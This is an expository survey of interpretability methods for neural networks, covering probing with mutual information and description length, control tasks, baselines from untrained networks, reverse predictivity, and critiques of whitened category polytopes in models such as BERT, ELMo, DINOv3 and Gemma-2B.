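Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a property that the activations encode and a task that the probe has learned. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag T, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations R are known. Processing data can't add information. The network computes R from the sentence S, so R holds no more information about the tag than S does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, S can in principle be recovered from R, so R holds no less either. The two amounts are therefore equal.

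This proof applies to any network, trained or not, that gives different sentences different activations. We would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, since it gives the closest estimate of the information.

They then estimated how much information BERT, a transformer from 2018, adds to fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduce it to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors to 0.39, so BERT adds 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, but it did better on the type of grammatical dependency in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent.

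In Turkish, BERT activations appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText vectors. This is impossible in theory, because a word's fixed vector can be computed from its BERT activation. The probe had failed to extract all the information from a limited amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues accept that the results of real probes therefore also depend on how easy the information is to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of that ease.

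This weakens their case for using the largest possible probe. The later layers of a network also have limited capacity, so it matters whether information is in a form they can readily use. If an unlimited probe reveals nothing about the network, researchers have a reason to limit the probe.

Their criticism of control tasks is harder to dismiss. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a look-up table that returns each word's tag from the training data, and the most common tag for words not in that data. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words.

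### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 50 per cent and 0.15 bits if p is 90 per cent. But Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must also account for the probe.

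In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe. She and Bob train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. A probe needs few examples to learn a property that is easy to read from the activations, so most of that property's labels take few bits to send. The variational code directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights in the total. The two codes gave similar results.

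Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

The embedding layer holds one fixed vector per word, so the vector for "love" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb. The random tags never vary with context, and the probe was more accurate on them than on the real ones. Code length still distinguished the two tasks, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

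The first contextual layer has a shorter code than the second for the real tags, although selectivity ranked the second higher. Both results can be right, because parts of speech are easier to learn from the first layer, but so are arbitrary facts about individual words. Which layer is better depends on whether the researcher wants to know how easily a probe can learn the property or how much more easily it can learn the property than random labels. Code length also depends on the family of probes and the training procedure, so it measures how easily those probes can extract the property, not how easily the network itself can.

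### Random labels also depend on the representation

Hewitt and Liang's method relies on the premise that only the probe can learn the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this premise. They had GPT-2 output the tag directly instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens.

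This prompting probe seemed to learn very little by itself. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, it scored 13.1 per cent on the real tags, barely better than always choosing the most common tag. But on the control task with the trained GPT-2, it scored 74.48 per cent, more than a conventional probe with a hidden layer (69.58) or a linear probe (48.75). It had the lowest selectivity of the three, even though it had also scored lowest with random weights.

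Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy fell to 7.66 per cent for the prompting probe, 45.71 per cent for the probe with a hidden layer and 35.76 per cent for the linear probe. If the probes had learned the random tags entirely by themselves, changing the network should have made little difference. Success on the control task depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations as well as on the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang had used the same dependence to explain the difference between ELMo's layers.

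High selectivity shows that a probe can extract a property more accurately than it can learn an arbitrary label for each word. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that the probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property, which is a riskier inference.

### Control tasks in current research

Probes can use shortcuts other than memorised words. A useful control leaves the suspected shortcut available to the probe but removes the property under study, so its design depends on the experiment. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares two sets of questions to probe for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The sets may also differ in style or topic, so in addition to random labels the paper requires a second control, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone.

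*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that keep track of a changing state, such as which brackets are still open. For its control task, it swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any pattern tied to position. On the bracket task, the control probes reach 24 per cent accuracy, which is as high as position alone allows, while the real probes reach 100 per cent.

Some comparisons called controls don't remove the property being probed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels and text-only classifiers, but it also tests activations compressed to 64 random combinations of their entries. It notes that the compressed activations keep part of the original representation, so a high score on them isn't a sign of an artefact.

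In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed two controls based on position. They asked two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to reason step by step, and saved the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks.

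Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore identify an activation's position in the reasoning and predict the usual success rate there. The *origin control* gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising positions. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's true success rate but randomises which questions succeed.

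Each score below is the probability, averaged over the tasks, that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position control is more relevant to the finding, because it shows how well the probe could score by recognising positions and using their real success rates. A probe that recognised every position could score 1.0 on the origin control, but that control's labels are arbitrary and don't reflect real success rates. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model, although on one task in Qwen it scored only 0.524, close to chance. Position therefore explains little of the average result. Other shortcuts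 remain possible. For example, if activations at digits recovered the answer more often than those at ordinary words, a probe that recognised digits would pass both controls.

### Accuracy does not reveal shape

All of these controls compare how well a probe predicts labels and don't test the geometry of the representation, so a probe can pass them and still misrepresent how a concept is arranged. Mehrafarin and Konstas found this for their own probes. They computed the vector along which the activations vary with the probe's output. This vector almost coincided with the difference between the average recovering and average failed activations (median cosine 0.99), but its median cosine with the probe's weights was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

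Even a perfect probe's weight vector can be a poor guide to the direction in which the network represents a property, because the probe also uses its weights to cancel noise. Suppose an activation has two entries, s + 3n and n, where s is the property and n is unrelated noise. To recover s exactly, the probe subtracts three times the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −3). But changing the property moves the activation along (1, 0), which is 72 degrees away from the weight vector.

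A probe's accuracy can't show the overall shape of a concept either. If each weekday has a single activation, a linear classifier can name all seven days correctly whether the activations are equally distant from one another, lie around a circle, or lie along a line at x = 1, 2, …, 7. On the line, it can give day k the score kx − k²/2, which is highest for the correct day. A control that shuffles the days' names at random is just as easy in all three cases, so the probe has the same accuracy and selectivity whether the days form a set of separate categories, a circle or a line.

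## Linear readout from random networks

Besides randomising the labels, as control tasks do, researchers can test a probe by keeping the real labels and using a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but a linear probe on its activations can often predict properties of its inputs accurately, even on held-out inputs. A good held-out score therefore doesn't by itself show that training the network produced a linear representation of the property.

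### Why random features are enough

A linear probe can't separate one pair of a square's opposite corners from the other pair. But if we give each corner (x, y) a third coordinate, cos(ax + by + c), with a, b and c drawn at random, the four points almost never lie on one plane. A linear probe can then separate them however they are labeled, even though a, b and c were chosen without using the labels.

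Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned this idea into a practical method. They wanted to speed up kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with stored training examples and become slow on large datasets. Their replacement computes a fixed list of random features and fits a linear model to them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the argument to probes:

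1. Draw d random settings ω₁, …, ω_d. Each defines one feature of the input, ψ(x; ωᵢ). In an untrained network, the settings are the random weights leading to one neuron.
2. Many properties z(x) equal a weighted average over all the features that the draw could have produced: z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ(x; ω)]. The weights β depend on the property.
3. Estimate this average from the d features at hand, as (1/d)[β(ω₁)ψ(x; ω₁) + … + β(ω_d)ψ(x; ω_d)]. This multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results, which is what a linear probe does.
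4. As in an opinion poll, a larger sample gives a smaller error. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest size a feature can have and R measures how large the weights β must be.

If K²R² is 10, for example, 1,000 random features reduce the expected squared error to 0.01 or less. Unlike Cover's count of separable labellings, this result applies to new inputs as well as training examples, so testing the probe on held-out data doesn't remove the problem. But R can be very large for a property that depends on the input in a complicated way, and for some properties no suitable weights exist. The result also doesn't show whether a particular network is wide enough.

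Random features can work very well in practice. On a forest cover dataset of 522,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht's linear model with random grid features had an error rate of 2.2 per cent, the same as an exact kernel machine, and took 25 minutes to train instead of 44 hours. The kind of random feature matters, since the error rate with 5,000 random cosines was 11.6 per cent.

Networks with random features usually need more width to match trained ones. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) tested transformers with random inner weights, training only the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. One such model with a width of 512 wrote largely grammatical stories but predicted text only about as well as a fully trained model of width 32.

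### A linear world model and a rich feature map

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network that can give the same probe score. In a linear world model, a chosen set of factors, such as the positions of objects in an image, accounts for most of the variance in the activations. In a rich feature map, the factors are linearly readable but make up a small part of a much larger, curved arrangement. Formally, let z be the factors, rescaled to have variance 1 and no correlations. The activation f is a linear world model of z if

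f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x),

where μ is a constant, the remainder ε is uncorrelated with z, and the variance of ε is at most a small multiple σ² of the variance that the factors contribute. "World model" is a grand name for this condition, which concerns only how much of the variance is linear in the chosen factors.

An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations. Its score is the forward R², the share of the factors' variance that it explains. *Reverse predictivity* measures the opposite, by fitting the best linear prediction of the activations from the factors:

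R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − W_rev z − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

Suppose the activations contain two uncorrelated factors with variance 1 each, along separate directions, and unrelated variation with a total variance of 8 along other directions. A probe can read each factor from its own direction, so the forward R², for predicting the factors from the activations, is 1. The reverse R², for predicting the activations from the factors, is 0.2, because the factors explain only 2 of the 10 units of variance.

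Even a perfectly arranged set of factors can't explain more variance than the same number of principal components. With r independent factors, the reverse R² therefore has a ceiling,

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Dividing the reverse R² by this ceiling makes networks with different spreads of variance easier to compare.

*Spectral concentration* measures whether the factors occupy the leading components. It takes the first r components, finds the share of each one's variance that the factors explain linearly, and averages the r shares. In the toy case, the result depends on how the unrelated variance is distributed:

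| Unrelated variance | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 directions with variance 0.1 each | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 directions with variance 4 each | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

With 80 weak directions, the factors are still the two largest components. With two strong ones, they are the smallest.

The remaining test is *transfer to a new condition*. A researcher fits a probe W_A under condition A, such as one drawing style, and applies it without refitting to inputs from condition B. The score is the correlation between W_A f(x) and z(x) over those inputs. A probe that relies on details of one style should fail in the other.

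### Training pressure in a simulated network

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a network whose factors they knew. They drew two factors at random between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines and fed the results to a network with 4 to 1,024 units. They either left its weights random or trained it, together with a linear readout, to recover the factors.

The random networks reached a forward R² close to 1 by a width of about 100, matching the trained ones. Their reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2. The theory predicts that reverse R² falls towards zero as unrelated variance accumulates, but these networks did not reach that limit. About a quarter of the variance in the 256 cosines was already linear in the factors.

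At a width of 1,024, the trained networks all had a forward R² of 1.000. Their reverse R² was 0.9935 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.7841 when it didn't. A probe wouldn't reveal any difference between the two training methods. If a factor varies by only a tenth as much as another, the readout needs weights ten times as large to recover it at the same scale. Weight decay penalises those larger weights, so it favours networks that give the factors more variance.

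The other tests separated trained from random networks less well at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for random networks and nearly 1 for trained ones. To measure transfer, the researchers fitted probes on factor values near the centre of the square and tested them further out. The widest random networks did almost as well as the trained ones.

### Six vision transformers

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes. Each scene contains four people and two animals, whose 12 position coordinates are the factors. Half the scenes are underwater and half are in the Wild West, with the same layout of factors. They tested six vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, and compared each with an untrained copy. The DINO models learned from images without labels, DeiT learned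 to classify images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Each cell gives the trained model's score, followed by the untrained copy's.

| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer between styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
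| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training improved every score, though only slightly for CLIP's transfer between styles. The trained models are still far from linear world models of the 12 positions. The larger DINOv3 models decoded the positions at least as well as the small one, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance. We would expect this if the larger models also represent more of everything else in the scene.

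The forward scores of the untrained copies depend heavily on how the probe is fitted. With a fixed penalty on large probe weights, the untrained DINOv3 base model scored 0.33. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, it scored 0.66, while the trained model's score hardly changed. The fixed penalty therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent benefit of training. Activations vary much less in the untrained models, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, which the fixed penalty discourages.

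The raw images are another sensible baseline. When Kutluozen and colleagues ran the tests on them, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the forward R² was 0.995. The reverse R² was 0.17, about the same as for the large DINOv3 model. That is 42 per cent of the ceiling for the raw images, a higher share than for any model in the table. By this measure, the trained models keep the positions more prominent than random networks do, but no more prominent than they were in the pixels.

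The results were similar for 20,000 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, with 40 yes-or-no attributes as the factors. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceilings, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for untrained copies. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 for the trained models and 0.02 to 0.03 for the untrained ones.

On simpler images, an untrained model can score higher than a trained one. On the 3D Shapes dataset, which shows a single object in a plain scene, the trained and untrained DINOv3 base models both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the untrained model had a reverse R² of 0.67 and the trained one only 0.11. Position, size and colour account for most of the differences between these images, so a random network whose representation stays close to the input scores well. The sign of this gap changed when the researchers encoded the same factors differently, so a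 reverse R² is meaningful only for an exactly specified set of factors.

### What a low score leaves open

A low reverse R² rules out only a linear world model of the chosen factors. Suppose the activations for the twelve months form a perfect circle and contain no other variation. If the factor is the month number from 1 to 12, the reverse R² is only 0.31, because most of the circle isn't a linear function of that number. The reverse R² is 1 if the factors are instead the sine and cosine of the month's angle. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a factor faithfully encoded along a curve scores low on their tests.

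A network can also use a direction with low variance. A later layer can compensate for a small signal with large weights, as the readout did in the simulation. Rare features have low variance too. One that has strength 1 in 1 per cent of inputs and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 0.01, even if it completely determines the output whenever it appears. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that steering along directions that fail their tests will break down under new conditions, but they haven't tested this.

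### Directions that do not transfer

Transfer depends less on variance. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested it in 46 trained vision models. One of their ten concept changes was from two to three, shown as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or rendered spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three, subtracted the activations and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the differences from other pairs, and compared the result with the one for random pairs of images.

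A direction matched held-out pairs significantly better than random in 99.1 per cent of tests when the pairs came from the same kind of image, and in 52.2 per cent when they came from a different kind. That second rate was 99.3 per cent for dog to horse, 46.9 per cent for two to three and 18.3 per cent for dry to wet. For two to three, 8 of the 12 transfers between different ways of showing the numbers failed the test in one transformer trained to classify images, while all 12 passed in a CLIP model.

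The 99.1 per cent is weaker evidence of a linear representation than it looks. Two groups of images will produce a consistent direction if their average activations differ, and they could easily differ in an untrained network. Passing the test across kinds of image is harder to explain that way, though a significant cosine can still be small. CLIP's direction from raised fingers to dots, for example, had a cosine of only 0.08. Small samples may also explain some of the failures, since several concepts had only 30 images per group.

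### Probes on untrained language models

Text makes it easy for a linear probe to predict sentiment or grammar from a random network that has learned neither. The probe can recognise common words from their random token vectors and give each roughly its own score, such as a positive one for "excellent" and a negative one for "dull". Random layers also mix in information about neighbouring words, which the probe can use.

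*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that probes could tag parts of speech well from untrained recurrent networks when they had plenty of labelled data. With less data, accuracy fell much more for untrained networks than for trained ones. Probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained networks than from the trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage at tagging didn't come from memorising words better.

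Voita and Titov separated the contribution of ELMo's trained layers from that of its trained word vectors by keeping the word vectors and replacing all the weights above them with random matrices. Their probes had hidden layers, so the results show how readable the labels are in general, not how readable they are to a linear probe. The table shows accuracy for the word vectors alone and for the first layer above them. It also shows the online code length for that layer, which is shorter when labels are easier to extract.

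| Task | Word vectors (%) | Random layer (%) | Trained layer (%) | Code length, random / trained (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 294 / 192 |
| Type of dependency | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 106 / 74 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,081 / 570 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 365 / 212 |

On parts of speech and dependencies, the random layer achieved about 70 per cent of the trained layer's improvement over word vectors. It achieved 16 per cent on phrases and 31 per cent on semantic roles (who did what to whom). Access to neighbouring words may be enough for much of the grammar in the first two tasks, while the other two depend more on training. Code length showed the effect of training more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, the two layers' accuracies differed by only 2.1 points, but the random layer's code was 53 per cent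 longer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared trained transformers with 100 randomised copies. Linear probes for sentiment beat chance at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and they were starting to do better than on the random copies in the later layers, so this isn't strong evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

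The same study predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers above them reduced it to about 0.38, while the trained layers did somewhat better. The random copies kept the trained token vectors, so the baseline shows how much the later layers added. Some of the geographic information in that baseline may therefore have come from training.

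For other properties, probes on an untrained network do little better than guessing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about animals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all four scored 1.0 with the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. Whether an animal is a mammal isn't a simple function of random token vectors, so a probe can't predict it for animals that weren't in its training data.

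Wording doesn't explain the accuracy of truth probes either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of true and false statements without using a language model, and they were close to chance on most datasets. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements translated Spanish words, accuracy was 49 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for published probes on two Llama-2 models. This is good evidence that the models learned something about truth that carries over between topics. It doesn't establish that truth accounts for much of the variance in their activations, or that the models use the probe's direction.

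Training can also greatly change a network's behaviour with little effect on what a probe can read. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design drug-like molecules. For drug-likeness, the R² was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, and the difference was at most 0.036 for any property. Only the trained network could design good molecules. The paper concludes that these probes can't detect what training achieved. A small gain over an untrained baseline therefore doesn't show that a network learned little, since it may have learned to use information that was readable from the start.

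Information can be equally readable from two networks even if its geometry differs between them. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) limited probes to small subspaces of BERT's activations and found that predicting parts of speech took more dimensions in an untrained BERT than in the trained one. Training had gathered information that was already available into fewer dimensions.

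## Categories as polytopes: what whitening and high dimension give for free

A probe or a steering vector suits a concept with two opposed values, such as male and female. But "mammal" has no opposite, and the kinds of animal have no natural order. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent a concept like "kind of animal" as a polytope, a flat-sided figure with one corner for each category. They found these figures in Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Critics then got much the same figures from nonsense categories and random vectors.

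### Which angles to measure

The proposal relies on angles between vectors, which depend on the choice of coordinates, and training doesn't determine that choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that if we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse, every token's score stays the same.

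Park and colleagues therefore add a principle. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Gender and language are, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes any two separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly drawn word is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves d free numbers, one per dimension, and they have no principle for choosing them. The simplest choice amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors:

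g(y) = C^(−1/2) (unemb(y) − m),

where m is the average unembedding vector and C the covariance matrix. Ordinary angles between the whitened vectors g(y) then serve as the causal ones. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* still builds on this construction.

Suppose a vocabulary consists of four words with the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The words move to the corners of a square, and the cosine between the first two drops from 0.8 to 0.

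### From word lists to category vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) define a category by the tokens that belong to it, such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger" for mammals. An ideal vector for "animal" would make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with that vector. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", moving along the vector would make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". They also prove that, with a suitable origin, every other word has a dot product of 0.

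The shared value gives each category's vector a length as well as a direction, so the category becomes a point. The polytope is the convex hull of these points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The points form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart) unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others. Park and colleagues prove that the categories must form a simplex if the model can set their probabilities freely. If three category vectors lay on one line, for example, moving along it could not make the third category more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the other two.

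Real models only approximate the ideal vector. Park and colleagues estimate it with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which a category's words have nearly equal values, well away from zero. They then scale the vector ℓ so that the projection g(y)ᵀℓ/‖ℓ‖² averages exactly 1 over the words used in the fit. Because this scaling produces an average of 1 for any list of words, the average isn't evidence of anything.

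### What whitening guarantees

Whitening a small vocabulary gives the same result whatever the words mean. Stack N centred token vectors as the rows of a matrix X. The matrix of whitened vectors is G = X(XᵀX/N)^(−1/2), with a pseudo-inverse if needed, and their dot products are the entries of

GGᵀ = N × (the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X).

If N is at most d + 1 and the vectors are in general position, the columns span all lists of N numbers that sum to zero, so the projection is the same for every such vocabulary. Each whitened vector has a dot product of N − 1 with itself and −1 with any other. Every pair therefore has a cosine of −1/(N − 1), which is −0.0005 for 2,000 tokens.

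The whitened tokens therefore form a regular simplex before anyone has defined a category. Six tokens can be divided into three pairs in 15 ways. If we take the midpoint of each pair as its category vector, all 15 divisions give an equilateral triangle of the same size.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues build their critique on this effect. They accept that it is only approximate in real models, which have more tokens than dimensions. Gemma-2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They argue that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, but whitening by itself also guarantees that cosines are typically small. It gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 along every direction, so the projections of all the words onto the direction of "dog" have a standard deviation of 1. The squared lengths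 of the whitened vectors average 2,048, so a typical vector has a length of about 45, and its cosine with "dog" is typically about 1/45, or 0.022. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions give the same figure, but whitening produces it for any vocabulary, trained or not.

This bears on the main evidence for the causal inner product. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts, such as singular to plural and English to French, and found most pairs nearly perpendicular after whitening. To their surprise, most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular without it. In Gemma-2B, angles reflected meaning only after whitening. But whitening would make most pairs nearly perpendicular in either model, even if the concepts were arbitrary.

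The pairs that aren't perpendicular could be more informative. Directions for related concepts, such as different verb endings, overlapped clearly. Part of this overlap may also be an artifact of the method, because the word lists share members. If the vectors for "accept", "accepts" and "accepted" were perpendicular and equally long, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" would still have a cosine of 0.5, since both subtract the same vector.

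A better test in the same study leaves out one word pair at a time and estimates the concept's direction from the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pair's difference aligned with that direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Whitening can't produce this alignment from unrelated vectors.

It is less clear that whitening picks out the right angles. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening helps transfer concept vectors from one language to another. They whitened the vectors, rotated one language's onto the other's, and undid the whitening. As a control, they repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the real variances but random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3 per cent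 of comparisons and fake whitening did so in 51.0 per cent, so the real directions made no detectable difference. But neither version beat plain rotation more often than chance, so the task may have been poorly suited to showing an advantage.

Another result from Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. Park and colleagues' formula for a steering vector multiplies the difference between word vectors by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which shifts the vector towards low-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues found that differences between unembedding vectors lie mostly in high-variance directions, while concept vectors from activations lie mostly in low-variance ones. In 13 of the 17 models, the concept vectors leaned towards low variance more than random directions did.

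Whitening can also be useful without being the only correct choice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first.

### Any few categories form a polytope

Three random points in a room form a triangle because they almost never fall on one line. Similarly, up to 2,049 random points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex with probability 1. Park and colleagues prove that categories form a simplex if the model can control their probabilities freely. The converse doesn't follow, so finding a simplex for a handful of categories isn't evidence that the model controls their probabilities freely, or even treats them as categories.

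In high dimensions, a polytope with few vertices encloses almost nothing, so what it encloses tells us little. If random points are scattered symmetrically around a centre, their convex hull misses the centre exactly when some hyperplane through the centre has all the points on one side. Cover's count of separable labellings gives the probability of this. In 2,048 dimensions, the hull of up to 2,048 points always misses the centre, and the chance of enclosing it reaches a half only at 4,096 points. Enclosing another random point would take more than 10^300 points, according to a theorem by Bárány and Füredi on points in a ball, which Golechha and colleagues cite.

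Park and colleagues projected Gemma's vocabulary onto the space spanned by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish. The words in each category gathered near that category's corner, while the rest of the vocabulary stayed near the origin. Arbitrary lists of words would produce the same pattern. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular and have length L, and we average 100 of them to get a category vector. Its dot product with each of those 100 words is L²/100, and with every other word it is 0. The 100 words land on one spot and all other words land at the origin, because the plot shows the same words that determined its axes. In Gemma the vectors are only nearly perpendicular, which blurs the spots.

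### Nonsense categories, joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues ran Park's published code, with the same settings, on material that should not have shown the structure. They tried three changes:

- **Nonsense categories:** they asked ChatGPT for five lists of roughly 100 unrelated objects each. The lists formed a simplex, as the kinds of animal had.
- **Random unembeddings:** they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The polytopes and right angles were still there.
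- **Emotions:** they used lists of emotion words, where they expected opposites such as joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Joy appeared perpendicular to sadness instead.

The random unembeddings are the most decisive of these because random vectors contain nothing about animals. A list from ChatGPT may not be truly random, since the model might favour some kinds of word. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and that is right for the plots.

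The emotion test is weaker. One of the original researchers replied that the plot used a vector for sadness and one for emotions in general, but none for joy. When he estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22. That is ten times the typical value for random vectors, so the two are somewhat similar, as we might expect of two emotions. The original team also argued that some contexts make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely, so the two concepts are causally separable and needn't be opposites under the team's inner product.

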